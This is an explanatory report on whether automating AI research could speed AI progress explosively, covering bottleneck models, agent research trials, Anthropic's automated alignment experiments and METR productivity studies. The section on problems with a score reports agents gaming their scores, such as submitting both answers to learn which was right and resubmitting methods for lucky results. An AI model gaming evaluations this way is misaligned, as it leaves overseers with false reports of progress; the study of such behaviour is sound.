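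Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, doubts that the economic estimates apply. They come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. His third argument relies on intuition about the question in dispute. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make software progress only six times as fast, since they could stop failing experiments early, test ideas on smaller models and come up with better ideas.

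Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. This doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because those models grow too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly.

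However, some algorithms work much better at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small gains when it uses little. Some past progress may therefore have depended on growth in compute, which a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would not have. Small experiments also vary in how well they predict large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but one of the five interviewees pointed out that training with human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 and might not have improved GPT-2.

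Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a fixed supply of computing power makes little difference until AI does about 100,000 times as much research work as people did. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. At the recent rate of growth, a 100,000-fold increase would take five years.

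### Training runs

If every new generation of models needed a three-month training run, and each run had to wait for the previous model, a laboratory could produce at most four generations a year. For a tenfold speed-up, each generation would have to bring at least two and a half years' worth of progress.

A laboratory could instead use some of its software improvements to shorten training. In an example from Forethought, training becomes 30 times as efficient after a two-month run. The laboratory could then cut the next run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time delays the acceleration but does not stop it.

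Davidson and Houlden test this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The results hardly change, and the chance of fitting three years of progress into one stays just under 60%. But the test covers only what happens after the initial jump, because their estimate for the jump is already meant to allow for training time. At their central values, the pace rises little after the jump, so training runs would not have to get much shorter. The test provides less evidence about whether a laboratory could shorten its runs enough to make the jump itself. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit progress.

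### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and examples produced by people. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems more capable than themselves.

Developers already have a partial solution in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from those that a computer has checked are correct. Much of AI research also allows this, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that a company could also organise many AI systems into a kind of bureaucracy that produces better work than any single system, and train the next model to imitate that work.

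Feedback is much slower where it depends on the physical world. Another interviewee gave robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors as examples, and thought that an abundance of AI researchers would do best to build laboratories that can test ideas quickly. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it becomes superhuman at biology or engineering. Slow data collection in a few large fields could lengthen the transition to superhuman AI even if nothing delayed AI research itself.

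### Dividing research among a million workers

Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models understate this problem. They allow for some duplication, but they assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Davidson and Houlden's model makes the same assumption, and they know of no good evidence for the figure they use.

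Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it, and then use what they learned to find the next one. A good simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but someone has to develop it first. The tools available at any given time therefore limit how many researchers can do useful work together.

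Many computations in an AI experiment or training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once without making each one faster. The AI researchers also have to choose different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. If a laboratory's tools let at most 10,000 of them work together productively, going from 1,000 to a million would help no more than going to 10,000 until the laboratory developed better ways to organise them.

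The effect on the development loop depends on how quickly those methods improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the limit never matters and the standard models hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, a historical value of r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

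At first, automation might raise the limit considerably. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs, while new human colleagues need months or years to catch up. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, and he notes that smarter individual researchers could speed up progress even where adding researchers can't.

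Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

### The September 2026 assessment

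Chan and colleagues consider most of these limits together and conclude that a software intelligence explosion is possible. They think existing evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent one. Tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent one either, they argue, if AI takes them over quickly enough. They call the evidence on computing mixed and expect the effect of data to differ widely between fields. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is still too weak to start an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

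The paper carries some weight because its co-authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at AI companies. But Davidson and Eth are also co-authors, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's work, and it gives no probability of its own. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they split research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this split, and better figures could show which of their two opposite results is closer to the truth.

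## AI agents given unpublished research questions: which tasks still need people

A laboratory can do without human researchers only if AI agents can take an open research question and work out an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' own researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

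Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The question in one was whether developers can measure and combine a language model's personality traits by treating them as directions in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The goal of the other was a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as hospital or bank records, has become less accurate because the data have changed, without anyone supplying the correct answers.

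### Good engineering, poor research

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for chips, and full access to the web. It could start other agents, check its remaining time and money, and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious answer.

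The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they met, including a missing folder that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and the graders said the ideas resembled their own early approaches.

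The agents' problems began when they first tested those ideas. They used small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped ideas on weak evidence. In the personality project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets in the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that.

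The agents received plenty of criticism, but it didn't help. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The detector agent eventually argued that a model's internal signals could not provide a better detector, because the few signals it had tried did not. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected it again.

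The graders used a conference review form and rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The work had some value. The personality agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without their content, did not make it behave badly more broadly. This surprised the agent's grader, David Africa of AISI. But he also found that the agent had chosen its five traits without a good reason, and that it had trained the model on text full of words typical of those traits, then measured the traits partly by counting the same words.

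### How much two papers can show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, to check whether the problem lay in Claude or in the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol also produced nothing novel. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Claude had stopped exploring too early and GPT-5.6 Sol too late, so both may have trouble dividing effort between looking for ideas and testing them.

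Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders had co-authored the study and had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim. AI companies have since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

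The study also had no human team working under the same conditions. A skilled researcher with six days might not have produced an acceptable paper either, since the originals took months. However, the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. More time would not obviously have fixed those problems, and the agents didn't use all the time they had.

### Problems with a score

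Anthropic's experiments in 2026 had nearly the opposite result. In the weak-to-strong experiment, where Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, success was a single number:

score = (trained model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

The "best possible result" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it gains 15 of the 20 possible percentage points. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

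In the follow-up paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none on a third scored zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. This made it hard to do well by exploiting one test. Methods also had to preserve the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one more test hidden to check whether the improvement was real. The best methods passed this hidden test for all ten behaviours.

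Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could see their scores and try again about 150 times. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those. Anthropic highlights in its summary that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

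These experiments therefore show that agents can search faster when a machine can grade each attempt, not that they have better ideas than people. In the second experiment, each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, followed by automatic scoring. Expert grading of the kind Kirgis and colleagues used takes days per paper. Even at one day each, grading 150 attempts would take a person 150 working days, or about seven months.

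Once someone has designed a reliable test, they have hardly more work to do when agents make 15,000 attempts than when they make 150. This is the exception to Liang's argument that bigger projects need more human work.

### Who chose the problem and the score

People made both choices in Anthropic's experiments, with automation in mind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the researchers "deliberately" picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist. In the second experiment, people selected the ten behaviours and the tests for them. Designing a good test is itself research, and it can be the hardest part. To score deception, for example, someone has to decide what counts as a lie and how to tell it from an honest mistake.

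The agents also kept finding ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others submitted both possible answers to the same test question and used the change in their score to work out which was right. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. In the second experiment, where the rules were stricter, a monitor confirmed cheating in 2.4% of attempts. In most of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

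A high score achieved without cheating may still not carry over to the real goal. The best weak-to-strong method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues also took one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea and suspect they set it up badly, but someone still had to check whether the method helped a large model.

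The second experiment came closer to the development loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for a weaker model, but the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training must also address problems the audit doesn't measure.

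More agents could make matters worse where no good test of their work exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so people and agents could both miss errors, leaving everyone confident in a flawed system. Research that makes AI more capable often has clearer scores, such as the cost of training a model to a given level. The share of work that needs people might therefore shrink faster in capabilities research than in safety research. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score.

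### Whether agents can choose directions

Two Anthropic experiments gave different results on how much agents gain from human guidance. In the first, agents made much more progress when each received a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these, they all drifted towards similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people they were compared with. In the second, 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's specific idea did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own. One explanation is that the starting points in the first experiment helped by leading agents to explore different ideas, rather than by providing much insight. Every agent in the second experiment also received a literature survey, which may have replaced some of what people would have contributed. In both experiments, the overall problem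 was chosen in advance.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its benchmark gives a model one of eight fixed problems, so it doesn't test how well the model picks problems. The model designs experiments and a separate agent writes the code, which keeps the model's coding skill from affecting its score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared models with the best human attempt on each problem. Models' final scores relative to that attempt have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

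That trend ignores how much computing each model used. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half as much computing, in experiments run one after another, has twice the taste. A model could therefore improve considerably on their main measure without raising its final score. Their measure is also closer to what matters in a laboratory where chips are the scarce resource.

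Judging an idea before trying it seems harder for agents. In *rTaste* (2026), agents repeatedly read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments, predicted the outcomes and chose among them. Comparing the predictions with the results of all 415 experiments showed that the agents were relatively weak at judging their own proposals. *rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that the companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend the money.

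This weakness may not last. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that training can improve a model's judgement at decision points in a long task, and that the better judgement leads to more successful work. Its test uses decisions where a record of the task shows which option turned out well. Such records are easy to collect when results arrive within hours. The result of choosing between two research programmes may take months to arrive, and a laboratory that picks one often never learns how the other would have gone.

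### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Under this definition, a person also has to turn a vague aim into a well-defined task, which is much of what the agents failed to do for themselves in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

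By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In an hour, an agent may produce more than a person would, or nothing useful. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it, while code, technical help and monitoring had all grown.

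OpenAI had a separate AI agent judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, though Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as roughly flat. The trend is hard to interpret because the tasks researchers hand over also changed, and leaving out uncertain cases could inflate the success rate if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

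Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the ones OpenAI mentions in its definition of an intern, which last a few days.

### Hours that nobody counted

People now mostly choose problems, decide what would count as an answer, notice when a project is going wrong, and judge whether a result is worth building on. But nobody in these studies measured how long that work took before AI, so we can't tell from them how large the human share is.

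OpenAI's intervention rate, for example, would count a task as one success with an intervention however long the intervention took. Suppose a task used to take a researcher six hours, and an agent now does it almost instantly apart from one human correction. If the correction takes ten minutes, the task goes 36 times as fast. If it takes an hour, because the researcher has to read the code and work out what went wrong, the task goes only six times as fast. If the agent has to wait until the next morning for an answer, the task may take longer than before, although the researcher can do something else in the meantime.

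The two NeurIPS papers leave the same gap on a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues report only that the original work took months, not how much of that time went to engineering and how much to the judgement that the agents lacked. If that judgement took half the time, automating the rest could make the work at most 2 times faster, whereas if it took a twentieth, the limit would be 20 times. The original researchers could probably have given a rough estimate of the split.

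## Why the human part is slow: a firm that demanded double output, and developers who misjudged their speed

The human part of AI research is slow partly because people think slowly and work only part of the day. They also put off work that their employer rewards less, and they can spend weeks on something without noticing that it is a mistake. Even an exact record of how long people spend on their part wouldn't show these causes. The causes matter because some of this time could disappear without AI taking over any more decisions.

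### A decision that takes ten days

Suppose a laboratory needs ten days to decide between two training methods. A researcher thinks about the choice for one day, then waits four days for a manager to approve the chips for a larger test. The team spends the remaining five days on the method that looked better, then discovers that it looked better only because of a bug.

Limited thinking speed explains the first day, so an AI system that did this thinking instantly would still leave nine days. The wait has more to do with money. Reading the request takes half an hour, but the company judges the manager on new results, and approving other people's requests doesn't count as one. The team spent five days on the wrong method because it failed to see something. This division isn't exact, since a manager with more hours in the day would get to the request sooner, and some wrong turns are unavoidable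 in research.

People could stay in charge and still save most of this time. If the manager were expected to give approval quickly, the wait might fall to half a day. If someone checked the first comparison for bugs, the wrong turn might take one day instead of five. The decision would then take two and a half days, with the same person doing the same thinking. In the earlier 100-step project, people keep ten days of work. Shortening all of it by the same proportion would raise the highest possible speed-up from 10 to 40.

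These figures are invented. The best evidence on how AI tools, output targets and misjudgement affect people's pace comes from ordinary software work, so applying it to AI research is an inference. Evidence from AI development itself includes counts of how often people review code and surveys of how much AI helps, but neither can establish what causes the delays.

### A target that counted finished code

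In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

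Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of that came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also placed no limit on AI spending, so other companies might gain less.

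The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, but rose as individual developers took up AI and gained experience with it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. None of these checks measures what the additional code was worth.

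Reviewing did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, or only about a tenth per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

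Rewards are one plausible explanation. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding a flaw in a colleague's code adds nothing to the count of merged pull requests, and may reduce it. A company that pays for visible output can therefore end up with too little review even if everyone agrees review is important. But every developer had the same target, and He and colleagues had no similar company without a target for comparison. Reviewers with a fixed number of hours might have done the same without a target.

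Open-source projects, where many contributors have no quota, suggest that code review can be thin even without pressure to meet one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects had no recorded review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers may have read the code without recording that they did.

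Less human review can also make work faster. At the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The company kept up largely by bypassing its human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically grew from 19% to 84%, and some changes began to receive automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet, and fixing those could take time later.

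Review has declined similarly in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Human review generally became less common as signs of automation increased. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40%. AI-written changes were typically reviewed less often than others, by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. These trends don't establish whether rewards caused the decline or whether research went faster as a result.

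### More code than finished software

A company can also lose time between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

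Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage of software development.

| What the developer produces | Output compared with no AI tools |
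|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding what to release. They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between incoming code and human effort at the next stage, at 0.25, which means stronger bottlenecks than the 0.5 in many of the earlier examples. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, and the effort stays fixed, then at σ = 0.25 even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. If the next stage works the same way, its output would rise by 10%.

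Some of the decline may have other causes. AI tools can write longer code for the same job, which would raise the line count without giving people more useful work to finish. Developers can also put more improvements into each release instead of releasing more often. The calculation with fixed human effort is also a simplification, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

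The extra releases don't seem to have led to more use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. AI research has no direct equivalent of that delay, because a laboratory can adopt its own improvements, though people still have to choose which ones.

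MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising companies to "look at where people are spending too much of their time" and apply AI there. A laboratory that followed this advice would next apply AI to review and approval.

### Why companies pay to remove the last human steps

The financial reason to automate a human step grows as everything around it gets cheaper. Benjamin Jones's model makes it possible to calculate how much. Let γ be the share of research tasks that machines do, and let C be how many times as much work a dollar buys from machines as from people on those tasks. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that spends its budget as productively as possible gives people this share of it:

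people's share of spending = 1 / (1 + γ / ((1 − γ) × √C))

The table shows what happens when machines do 90% of the tasks. The last column assumes machines then learn half of the remaining tasks and do them as quickly as the first 90%.

| Cost advantage of machines (C) | People's share of spending | Gain in research pace from automating half of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None |
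| 100 | 53% | 1.7 times |
| 10,000 | 92% | 3.4 times |

If machines cost as much as people for the same work, automating more tasks gains nothing. Once machines are 10,000 times as cost-effective, people take up most of the budget while doing a tenth of the tasks, and replacing half of their work more than triples the pace. Laboratories therefore have a reason to spend money and effort on removing a human step that slows everything down, and competition between them adds to the pressure.

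At the company with the output target, monthly spending on Claude Code, a coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, far faster than output. That is still small compared with an engineer's salary, so saving an hour of an engineer's time can justify a lot of AI work. But this comparison doesn't account for how well the AI does the task. A company may remove review even when keeping it would save money, because the cost of a review is easier to find in the accounts than the cost of the errors it would have caught.

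Companies also have financial reasons to keep secrets, and secrecy can make people repeat work. A laboratory gains little by telling its competitors that an experiment failed. If four laboratories each spend two weeks on the same bad idea, they use eight weeks of work to learn one thing. Managers who fear leaks can cause the same waste inside a company by keeping one team's results from another. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may find a mistake in the first team's experiment. It is hard to estimate how much time AI research loses to secrecy, since outsiders can't count failures that companies don't disclose.

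AI agents with access to all of a company's experiment records could avoid much of the repetition inside that company, but working faster wouldn't keep them from repeating failures that a competitor had kept secret.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

People can only remove a delay if they notice it, and they may be poor judges of how fast they work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7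 Sonnet.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to the following:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

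The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who had known that it slowed them down could have worked by hand. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, and the AI's unreliability and lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. Other settings could produce a different result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI reduced the time 96 Google engineers spent on a task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

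The 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest, because AI agents have become much more capable. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

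By then, the trial could no longer measure the effect properly. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily tell how long a task had taken.

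A trial can miss a large gain if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI reduces four of them to six minutes each but doesn't help with the other six. AI cuts the total from 10 hours to 6.4. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured gain is zero. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much larger.

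Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on the judgements that proved unreliable in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made their tasks three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might produce an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

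METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. It recommends that AI companies ask about value as well as speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more objectively than the workers. The same caution applies to staff surveys at Anthropic.

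Records of actual work have limits too. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff to estimate that their tasks went between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as without it. The analyst treats these figures as a loose upper bound on the real productivity gain, because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, and because finishing a task ten times as fast may not produce ten times as much value.

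A laboratory loses time when its researchers misjudge how much an agent helps. If they overestimate the help, they spend time correcting the agent's work, and if they underestimate it, they keep doing steps by hand that they could have delegated.

### Progress and ideas that experts missed

The experts in METR's first trial expected too much of AI, but forecasters have also expected too little. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast AI's best score by mid-2022 on MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the median forecast was about 13%. The actual score was 50%. One possible lesson is that AI can improve rapidly on tests before it becomes equally useful in everyday work.

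Underestimating AI could slow research if a laboratory doesn't prepare to delegate work that agents will soon be able to do. This is an inference, since the contest measured only what people expected.

Researchers can also overlook improvements to the AI systems themselves. In 2020, a team at OpenAI concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022, DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its Chinchilla model was a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher model but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, using about the same computing power for training.

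This example comes from AI research, and DeepMind measured the improvement directly. Laboratories could have run similar experiments two years earlier, so the wait for better chips doesn't fully explain the delay. But we can't tell from this example how often researchers miss such improvements. The famous cases are ones that somebody eventually noticed, and they seem more obvious afterwards than they did at the time.

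Specialisation may be one reason people miss ideas. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller part of it, which Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". A useful combination of ideas can then go unnoticed because no one knows both parts. AI systems can draw on many fields at once, and Jones points to GNoME, a system for discovering materials, as an early sign that they can find combinations people would struggle to see. In the ten-day decision, an AI system with that breadth might recognise the bug from another team's work and save most of the five days, while a person still made the choice. But if it had learned from the same papers as the team, it might also share their mistake.

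## Anthropic in 2026: a measured speed-up with people still in charge

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure directly how fast a whole AI company is improving its models, which studies of individual developers can't establish. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing, spending on AI agents and employee surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

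METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, but some disagreed.

### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence of a speed-up is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

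The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR offers two explanations for the lower pooled figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, so some of the recent gain would just be scores catching up with ability. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make other companies' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation would make 1.4 more believable than 1.9.

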